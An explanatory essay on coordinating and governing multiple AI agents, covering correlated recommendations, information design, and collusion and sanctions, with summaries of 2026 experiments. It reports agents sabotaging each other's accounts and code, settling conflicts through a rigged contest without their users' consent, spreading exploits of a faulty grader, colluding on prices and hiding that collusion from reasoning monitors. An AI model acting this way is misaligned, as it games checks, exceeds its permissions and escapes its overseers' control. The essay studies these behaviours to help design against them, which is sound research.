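The coordinator can do better than 5 by drawing "both light" more often. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) confirms that the highest possible total in this game is 10.5, or 5.25 each, with "both light" drawn half the time and the other two outcomes a quarter of the time each. An agent that hears "light" then expects 14/3 whether it obeys or switches. A designer who doesn't want obedience to depend on this tie should draw "both light" a little less than half the time.

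The scheme depends on keeping each agent's recommendation secret from the other. If the coordinator announced "both light" publicly, each agent would know that the other meant to run a light job and would switch to a heavy one. Unsigned claims between the agents do no harm. Each agent would like the other to believe that it had heard "heavy", so neither has reason to believe the other. But suppose the coordinator signs its recommendations and the agents can forward them. An agent that hears "heavy" has no reason to hide it, so if A hears "light" and B forwards nothing, A can conclude that B also heard "light" and run a heavy job. If both reason this way, both run heavy jobs and get 0. Letting the agents communicate can therefore undo the coordination that private recommendations achieve.

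Recommendations also can't make an agent choose a dominated action. In the tests game, A would skip tests regardless of the coordinator's recommendation, because skipping is better for A whatever B does. *CoopEval*'s mediator avoided this problem by acting for the agents that delegated to it, while a coordinator only advises agents.

A coordinator needs to know the agents' payoffs to draw the right outcomes. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) considers a coordinator that doesn't know them and sees only what each agent does after hearing its recommendation. When an agent disobeys, the coordinator learns something about its preferences. If the right outcome depends on private information, the coordinator also needs honest reports, unless it can verify them. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) uses the verifiable case, in which only obedience matters, as a benchmark.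 Agents with different principals may have no coordinator they all trust, and *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) gives a procedure that lets the players do without one.

### Choosing what each agent learns

A designer who knows something relevant to the agents' choices can decide how much of it to reveal. Economists call this *information design*. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the standard version, called Bayesian persuasion. The designer, called the sender, commits to a rule for what to signal in each situation before learning which situation has arisen. The receiver, which knows the rule, uses the signal to update its beliefs and takes the action that is best for it. The payoffs and the available actions stay the same.

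Suppose that in the tests game, an agent later has to rework 30% of its modules, and only the host, which sees the schedule, knows which ones. Tests for a reworked module save the agent 2 units, in addition to the 2 they save the other agent. Without the schedule, the agent expects a module's tests to save it 0.6 units. They cost it 1, so it skips them. If the host reveals the schedule, the agent writes tests for the 30% of modules that it will rework.

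The host can do better by revealing less. It flags every module that the agent will rework and a random 3/7 of the others. This flags 60% of all modules, half of which will need rework. An agent that sees a flag expects tests to save it exactly 1, so it is willing to write them. (Flagging slightly fewer of the others would make it strictly prefer to write them.) Each agent now gains nothing on average from its own tests but gets 1.2 per module from its partner's. Both are better off than under full disclosure, which would give each agent 0.3 per module from its own tests and 0.6 from its partner's.

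The host must commit to the rule. If it could choose flags freely, they would be cheap talk, and it would flag every module because it always wants tests. Agents would then learn nothing from a flag and would skip the tests again.

In *Adaptive Information Modulation* (2026), Chen, Ilami and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program, the governor, to decide what to reveal to language-model agents. An earlier version, *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation* (2024), describes the experiment in detail. Twenty copies of Llama 3 70B played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a random network for 20 steps. Each got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got 0. At each step, the governor chose how much of the past each agent would see, to raise the total payoff. The table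 gives averages over ten runs.

| What the agents saw | Cooperation, average | Cooperation, last step |
|---|---|---|
| **Both players' last choices** | 62% | 80% |
| **Last choices and both players' overall records** | 11% | 4% |
| **Last choices, own record and neighbours' records** | 76% | 88% |
| **Whatever the governor chose** | 88% | 100% |

The agents' responses to mutual defection explain much of this. After a round in which both had defected, an agent that saw only the last choices cooperated 49% of the time, so pairs could escape mutual defection by chance. An agent that also saw how often it and its neighbours had cooperated never cooperated if the rate was low and always did if it was high. A governor can therefore probably raise cooperation by showing agents records of frequent cooperation and withholding records of rare cooperation. The models in *CoopEval* also cooperated less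 when they saw fuller records.

Agents that knew about such a governor might react differently. They could treat a missing record as a bad one, just as an agent in Bayesian persuasion takes the sender's rule into account. The prompt Chen and colleagues print doesn't mention the governor. They also changed the starting conditions. Llama always defected in the first round until they added a sentence asking it to act as if it were taking part in the scenario. It then cooperated about half the time, and they kept the sentence because they wanted some initial trust, as people might show. The experiment shows that choosing which information agents see can have a large effect on one model, but the same governor might not work with others.

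### Agents with conflicting instructions

Sometimes agents don't know that other agents exist. In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of one model access to the same program on a shared machine. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different programming language, so no result could satisfy all three orders. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials for each model.

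Every model escalated the conflict. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into truce, force (one agent locks the others out), passivity (all but one give up) and no settlement.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** | Mostly by force or without a settlement |
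| **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** | Mostly settled within two hours |
| **Mythos 5** | 98% in a truce, mostly within two hours |

The 98% doesn't mean that Mythos 5 avoided fighting, because models of its class often locked the others out first. In some runs they then undid the lockout and agreed on a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

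Agents that reached a truce often did so through notes in shared files or messages attached to their code changes. They explained their orders, apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to step in. Nothing held the agents to what they wrote, and each stood to gain if the others believed it and stopped. All three agents were copies of one model, so they may have been unusually ready to trust each other. The experiment didn't include an agent that would promise to stand down and then carry on.

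Agents can also agree to a truce without consulting their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. This resolved the conflict but created a control problem, because none of the users had agreed to a contest. Anthropic varied the model but not what the agents knew, so we can't tell how much of the fighting would have been prevented by a sentence telling them about the other agents.

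### Whether to close the channels

A designer can treat communication as a permission and block it. Supporters of blocking point out that agents use messages to collude and to spread ways of cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. Opponents argue that agents without official channels will find unmonitored ones. The Indian Express reports that in July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a test and went on to break into an outside company's systems. Both sides can cite this incident, because the messages helped the agents do harm and isolation failed to prevent them.

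In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. To prevent that, a designer would have to hide prices from competing sellers, which is difficult if buyers need to see them.

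Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026, provides the main evidence for keeping communication channels open. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a form a computer could check. The agents had a public board, direct messages and a shared library, and the system automatically added every proof the grader accepted to the library. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that any submission bypassing the check would be rejected, but only the grader enforced these rules.

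In the first hour, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader. Its fraudulent proofs went into the library, where other agents studied and copied them, and within half an hour the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34. The agents fell into four groups:

- 9% cheated without hesitation.
- 5% refused at first and cheated later.
- 24% objected publicly or privately.
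- 62% never noticed.

The incentives favoured cheating. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so honest agents lost problems to cheats while they worked. Agents could also see growing evidence in the library that nobody was enforcing the rule, and one that changed its mind wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff".

The objectors used the same channels. They audited the library, warned their peers on the board and in direct messages, organised boycotts and proposed fixes to the grader. They also filed complaints, but nobody read them until the run was over, so the objectors exposed the cheating without stopping it. The DeepMind researchers recommend giving agents channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored", because agents without legitimate channels will build hidden ones.

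The case shows that agents can spread a cheat and also object to one without being asked. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But the 24% can't be treated as a result from 100 separate agents, because the agents influenced each other and all ran on the same model. The case also can't show that closing the channels would have been worse, since testing that would require swarms that differ only in their channels. Without the library, the other agents would have had to find the flaw themselves, although one fast cheating agent might still have claimed most of the remaining problems.

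*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the controlled comparisons that a case study lacks. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The figures below come from several experiments, mostly with GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

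| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| **Nothing, because it worked alone** | 7% |
| **Only honest work by teammates** | 4% |
| **A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted** | 94% |
| **The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision** | 68% |
| **A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected** | 34% |
| **An unmarked cheat and an honest agent's warning** | 20% |
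| **An accepted cheat and the same warning** | 82% |

Agents may cheat because they take acceptance as permission. With no cheat in view, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when their instructions did not say this. Seeing a cheat also shows agents how to pass, which would explain why many copied one that the reviewer had rejected. Deleting rejected work from the shared record may therefore be safer than labelling it.

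Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents said nothing, and 12% if they posted warnings. In other large teams whose agents saw no earlier work, only 2 of 314 cheated, so hiding earlier work limited cheating more than warnings did. But these agents could solve their problems alone, and Vaid didn't test whether agents cut off from one another would look for another way to communicate.

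The results suggest that a designer could hold back submitted work until it passes a second check, but let warnings through immediately. In DeepMind's swarm, the grader's mistakes went straight into the library as accepted work, the kind of message that spread cheating most in Vaid's experiments. Speed matters because a warning did much less after a cheat had been accepted. When the cheat was unmarked, a second warning cut the number of cheats from 12 in 80 agents to 2.

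The risk of sharing work depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so sharing work posed little risk with that model on these problems. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid therefore recommends evaluating models when they can see other agents' graded work, because a model that seldom cheats alone may cheat nearly every time in a team.

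## Collusion, sanctions and who bears a group's loss

*Collusion* is coordination among agents that benefits them and defeats the designer's purpose. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes it as undesired cooperation. Agents that can keep a useful agreement can also keep a harmful one, and their behaviour may look the same in either case, so a designer has to ask who loses by the agreement.

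### Two firms that hold back output

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, and each has an agent that decides how many units to make. Economists call this a *Cournot* market. If the firms make q_A and q_B units, the price exceeds the cost of making a unit by 12 − q_A − q_B, so A's profit is q_A(12 − q_A − q_B). A's best reply to any q_B is (12 − q_B)/2. The only Nash equilibrium is for each firm to make 4 units. Their joint profit is highest when they make 6 units in total, for example 3 each.

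| | A makes | B makes | A's profit | B's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both compete** | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| **Both collude** | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| **A cheats on B** | 4.5 | 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 | 28.1 |

The last column is the most buyers would have paid for their units minus what they did pay. Collusion leaves the firms 4 better off in total and the buyers 14 worse off. The firms face a social dilemma like the tests game, but a designer who runs the market for the buyers wants them to defect. If the firms were selling fish from a shared stock, the same designer might welcome their restraint.

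Repeated play supports this agreement just as it supports cooperation that is wanted. Let δ be the value of the next round relative to this one, and suppose each firm responds to cheating by making 4 units in every later round. A firm that keeps colluding earns a discounted total of 18/(1 − δ), and one that cheats earns 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as profitable if δ is 9/17 (about 0.53) or more. With five firms, the threshold rises to 9/14 (about 0.64).

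Language-model agents roughly follow this pattern. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents settled on prices above the competitive level, while short-sighted ones priced competitively. Groups of three patient agents raised prices by 36%, groups of four by 11% and groups of five by 3%. In the Cournot example, the threshold for δ rises only from 0.57 with three firms to 0.64 with five, so the price increases probably shrink more because larger groups are harder to coordinate than because they require more patience.

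Firms that can see each other's output or prices can collude *tacitly*, that is, without exchanging messages, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, notes that the major economies punish explicit collusion but mostly allow the tacit kind.

A high price alone doesn't prove collusion, since an agent may have misjudged demand. Collusion lasts because the agents punish cheating, and *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests for that enforcement directly instead of judging outcomes or reading the agents' reasoning. Investigators can also rerun an AI agent from an earlier point, which they can't do with a person. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes how Fish and colleagues did this with a pricing agent after replacing its notes with text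 expressing concern about price wars. The agent then charged more.

### How large a fine must be

Each firm gains 2 per round by colluding instead of competing. If the designer detects collusion with probability p in each round and fines each firm S, the gain disappears once pS is above 2. If p is 0.1, the fine must be more than 20, which exceeds the firm's whole profit for the round. If δ is 0.9, an expected fine a little above 1.75 is enough to stop collusion, because the firms then do better by cheating on each other.

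False alarms weaken the deterrent. If the designer also fines competing firms with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f)S > 2. With p at 0.5, the fine must be more than 4 if there are no false alarms and more than 20 if f is 0.4.

A fixed fine also doesn't lower the price unless it ends the agreement. If each firm expects a fine of 1 per round, colluding still brings it 1 more than competing, and 3 units each is still the best plan. Suppose the firms instead expect to pay back a quarter of the overcharge, which is the units sold times the amount by which the price exceeds its competitive level. Their best joint output rises from 6 to about 6.7, and the price falls from 6 above cost to about 5.3. If they expect to pay back half, their best joint output is 8, the same as when they compete. Garra cites a similar result from Joseph Harrington's model of cartels, in which fixed fines alone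 don't change the long-run price but damages lower it.

Garra tried both warnings and damages on two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that set prices against each other. With no regulator, prices were above the one-round equilibrium in 76% of runs when the prompt stressed protecting profit, and in 29% when it mentioned that lower prices sell more. A warning in the prompt reduced above-equilibrium prices but didn't eliminate them. Expected damages brought prices close to the equilibrium, and adding an active third seller pushed them below it. But designers can calculate an overcharge only if they know the competitive price, and real markets lack the known demand formula of Garra's simulated market.

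### Sanctions in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor that could fine agents would stop them from colluding. Their condition for deterrence is pS ≥ Δπ, where S is the size of the sanction, Δπ is the gain from collusion per round, and p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction "within the monitoring window". Because Δπ is measured per round and p per window, the two sides are comparable only if the window is one round long. If detection takes five rounds, the firms in the example have already gained 10 each.

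In the experiment, two language-model agents each ran a firm that could make two products. The prompts told them to maximize long-run profit. They saw past outputs, prices and profits and kept notes, but they couldn't send messages. The collusion at issue was *market division*, in which each firm concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival. There were six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three with two copies of one model and three mixed. Each pairing ran 15 times under each of three regimes:

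- **No governance.** The agents got only their business instructions.
- **Written prohibition.** The prompt banned coordination, market division and holding back output, and said that the firms might be monitored.
- **Monitoring and sanctions.** A program checked the firms' outputs against fixed thresholds. A breach brought a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and in the worst cases a temporary ban from the market. Every prompt showed both firms' standing and explained how to recover it.

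Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sorted the runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far one firm dominates each product and how far each firm specialises, compared with the Nash equilibrium. Some specialisation is normal because each firm has a product it makes more cheaply. With the demand and costs of the earlier experiment they replicated, competing firms would put about 64% of their output into the cheaper product. A run counts as severe when that share reaches about 84%.

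| | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Average tier** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

With 90 runs per regime, the first row corresponds to 45, 40 and 5 runs, and the published shares for each tier reproduce the averages. Sanctions lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The prohibition lowered it for Grok-4 Fast, from 3.20 to 2.40, but raised it for GPT-5 Mini, from 2.93 to 3.60. The five fewer severe runs out of 90 under the prohibition could easily be chance, so there is no reliable evidence that it helped.

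### What the detector measures

The detector and the outcome score use the same two measures, market concentration and specialisation. The notices also include instructions to diversify. The experiment therefore shows that agents produce less of a pattern when a program fines them for it and sends instructions for avoiding it, but not that buyers paid less.

In the replicated experiment, each product's price was 100 minus half its total output, and each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. If the firms competed, the price would be about 63 and each would earn about 1,444 per round. If each instead agreed to make 30 units of each product, the price would be 70, the same as if they had divided the market perfectly, and each would earn 1,500. The outcome score would still put this agreement in tier 0 because neither firm specialises, though the detector might flag it because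 it also checks for outputs that stay too similar.

The score can also be too high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that firms in the earlier experiment often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The score treats this as severe, but the price would be 57.5, lower than under competition. Their own main results include profits but not prices. Profits fell by 16% with sanctions, but the fines may account for part of that fall.

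It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or other sanction, so the sanctions seem to have corrected the agents after the fact more than they deterred them. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much effect the instructions had on their own. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose testing for this.

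### When a written rule is enough

Like Garra's warning, prohibitions in other pricing experiments failed to prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended towards tacit collusion even when their prompts told them not to collude.

In a different task, a detailed written rule prevented every violation. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), a planning agent chose a specialist to work on a restricted file. An outside specialist brought a higher payoff, but sending the file out required approval. With no rule, the agent broke the restriction in 46 of 384 runs. A short rule reduced this to 27, and under the detailed rule the agent never tried to break it. A program that enforced the file's original restrictions also allowed no violations, but it had to block attempts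 in 51 runs.

The two results probably differ because the rules banned different kinds of things. In the file task, the rule banned a definite act by one agent, and an agent that asked for approval earned 9 instead of 10. In the market, the rule banned a pattern that depended on both firms, and the prompt containing it also told the agents to maximize profit. An agent that specialises because its costs are lower can't easily tell when specialising breaks the rule. The file task had 0 violations in 384 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

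### Who bears the loss when a group fails

The monitor in *Institutional AI* fined particular firms, but sometimes a designer knows only that a group has failed and has to decide which agent to shut down or restrict. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested how this choice affects the agents' behaviour.

In Chen's game, three agents hold a total of 12 units of resources and must together contribute a threshold amount to a fund within three rounds. If the fund is short after the first or second round, a rule determines whether an agent is eliminated, which removes its remaining resources from the game. If the fund is still short after the third, all remaining agents are eliminated. Chen prompted the agents to survive and become the richest. Chen tested five rules in each of 228 contexts, which combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 thresholds. Seven populations, each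 made up of copies of one model, played 33,924 games in total. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated under each rule.

| Population | Nobody until the end | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
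| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Within each population, the gap between the best and worst rule was between 22 and 58 percentage points. Each rule can fail in its own way:

- **Nobody until the end.** Holding back has no immediate penalty, so each agent may wait for the others to pay. If nobody pays, one agent often can't reach the threshold alone.
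- **One at random.** Paying doesn't make an agent any safer from the draw. In the games that GPT-5.1 failed, about half of its first-round explanations said so, and the agents paid in only 37% of the threshold in that round.
- **One by vote.** Agents keep their resources to bargain with. In its failed games, GPT-5.1 paid in 5% of the threshold in the first round, and each agent voted out took resources with it.
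- **The poorest.** Paying makes an agent poorer and so puts it at risk. If the others can reach the threshold without the poorest agent, they can also wait for its elimination and then pay.
- **The richest.** Agents pay just enough to avoid being the richest, and the fund falls slightly short. The rule then removes the resources that the group needed most. With GPT-4.1 mini, the survivors of a failed game could still cover the shortfall only 33% of the time, compared with 96% under the rule that eliminates the poorest.

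Chen concludes that there is no safe default. Eliminating the richest was safest for Gemini 3 Pro and worst for four other populations. But waiting until the end was safest for six of the seven populations, so a designer who doesn't know which of these models they will get should probably choose that rule. The rule's advantage is partly mechanical, because the agents can fail twice before they lose anyone.

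None of Chen's five rules makes an agent's loss depend on how much it contributed. In the Cournot example, a fine works because firms that compete avoid it. Chen's rules select the agent to eliminate by what agents have left, by chance or by vote, so an agent can contribute its full share and still be eliminated. A rule that eliminated whichever agent had contributed the smallest share of its resources would be closer to a sanction, but Chen didn't test one.

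### Naming the loser

Chen also tested whether agents behave differently when they are told which agent will lose. In a one-round version played by GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of games when the agents were told it would be, and in 22% when they weren't told who would be. The rule was the same in both versions. Agents contributed an average of 29% of the threshold when they were told and 129% when they weren't.

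Chen attributes this to the prominence of the named target rather than the payoffs. But an agent that doesn't know who will be eliminated also doesn't know its own payoffs, so the rich agents may have paid more because they now thought they were at risk themselves. In the three-round game, removing dramatic language but keeping the same information only reduced the share of games in which the poorest agent was eliminated from 87% to 84%. This suggests that the information matters more than the wording.

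Hiding the target worked less well over three rounds, with the poorest agent eliminated in 65% of games. After the first elimination, agents correctly guessed the rule in 65% of their explanations. Hiding the target also meant that, under the rule against the richest, rich agents no longer knew they should pay to protect themselves, and eliminations rose by 29 points.

The game leaves out most of what real agents can do, such as sending messages and forming agreements. Its agents can't suffer partial losses, and most of the seven models are small or old. Some of the ruthless behaviour may also come from bad arithmetic. In one example, an agent planned to let the poorest be eliminated and then pay 12 units by itself, although the richest agent in that game had only 10. Chen doesn't recommend applying the numbers to other systems, and suggests that designers rerun the test with their own rules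 and models, and again whenever either changes.

### Which human tools carry over

Regulators have long experience with human cartels. Idowu and colleagues sort the regulators' tools into five groups and look for a counterpart to each for AI agents. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

| Tool | Among people | Among AI agents | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Fines, bans from public contracts | Lower reward, fewer tools, exclusion | Finding the agent responsible |
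| **Leniency and whistleblowing** | Immunity for the first firm to confess | Rewards for the first agent to leave or report | False reports |
| **Monitoring and audits** | Statistical checks of bids | Complete logs, replays, random audits | Telling coordination from shared habits |
| **Market design** | Sealed bids, easier entry | Hiding rivals' actions, changing the mix of agents | Blocking wanted cooperation too |
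| **Governance** | Staff rotation, independent observers | Rotating models, separate overseers, a shutdown switch | Overseers that collude as well |

Monitoring may work better on AI agents than on people, since designers can log and replay everything the agents do. Reading the agents' reasoning is less reliable. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports steering agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition in a way that another language model couldn't detect from their written reasoning. Two copies of one model may also choose the same price because they reason in the same way, and a monitor could mistake this for an agreement.

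The evidence that mixing different agents prevents collusion is weaker than Idowu and colleagues suggest. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of different models divided the market about as much as identical pairs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a larger and a smaller language model still raised prices by 21%. Collusion collapsed only when a language model faced an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Adding sellers may be a more reliable way to reduce collusion, since it helped in both that study and Garra's.

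Leniency is harder to design well. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee to guarantee the income of the first agent that breaks an agreement, but only if the others punish it. In the Cournot market with δ at 0.9, a firm expects 180 from colluding and 164.25 from cheating. A guarantee of slightly more than 17.75 in every later round would make cheating more profitable. If both firms know this, neither can trust the other to collude, and the designer pays nothing. But two competing firms could stage a betrayal to collect about 1.75 per round from the designer for as long as the guarantee lasted. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting in this way.

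*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that existing law can't handle agents that collude without leaving evidence of intent. It proposes requiring reasoning agents to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. Critics can reply that simulated markets exaggerate collusion, and that the law shouldn't be stricter with machines than with people who do the same thing. The paper answers the second objection by arguing that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because they rarely manage it. A certificate would still cover only the patterns that the tests measure, a weakness it would share with the detector in *Institutional AI*.

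### Agents that can be copied

A sanction also has to fall on someone who can't easily avoid it. Suppose the designer detects collusion half the time and fines the agent 5. The expected fine of 2.5 exceeds the gain of 2 from colluding. But if the agent's principal can abandon it and start a new copy for 1, the expected cost of being caught drops to 0.5, and collusion is profitable again. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could also change 1% of a model's parameters and present it as new, and that there is no accepted standard for when a modified agent becomes a different one.

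The designer can solve part of this problem by fining the principal, or by requiring a deposit of 5 before an agent may trade. These measures can be unfair, because the principal may not have told its agent to collude. If a hundred firms each use a copy of the same model and two copies collude, the designer also has to decide what to do about the other 98 copies. Those copies would probably behave the same way in the same situation, but their principals have done nothing wrong.

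Replacing the agents may not end the collusion either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies language-model agents that check each other's work and have begun to waive a rule they can't satisfy. It reports that the collusion continues after the incentive that produced it is gone, and that the agents' memory carries it, often even when only part of that memory is kept. A designer who installs a new model but gives it the old agent's notes may therefore get the same collusion.
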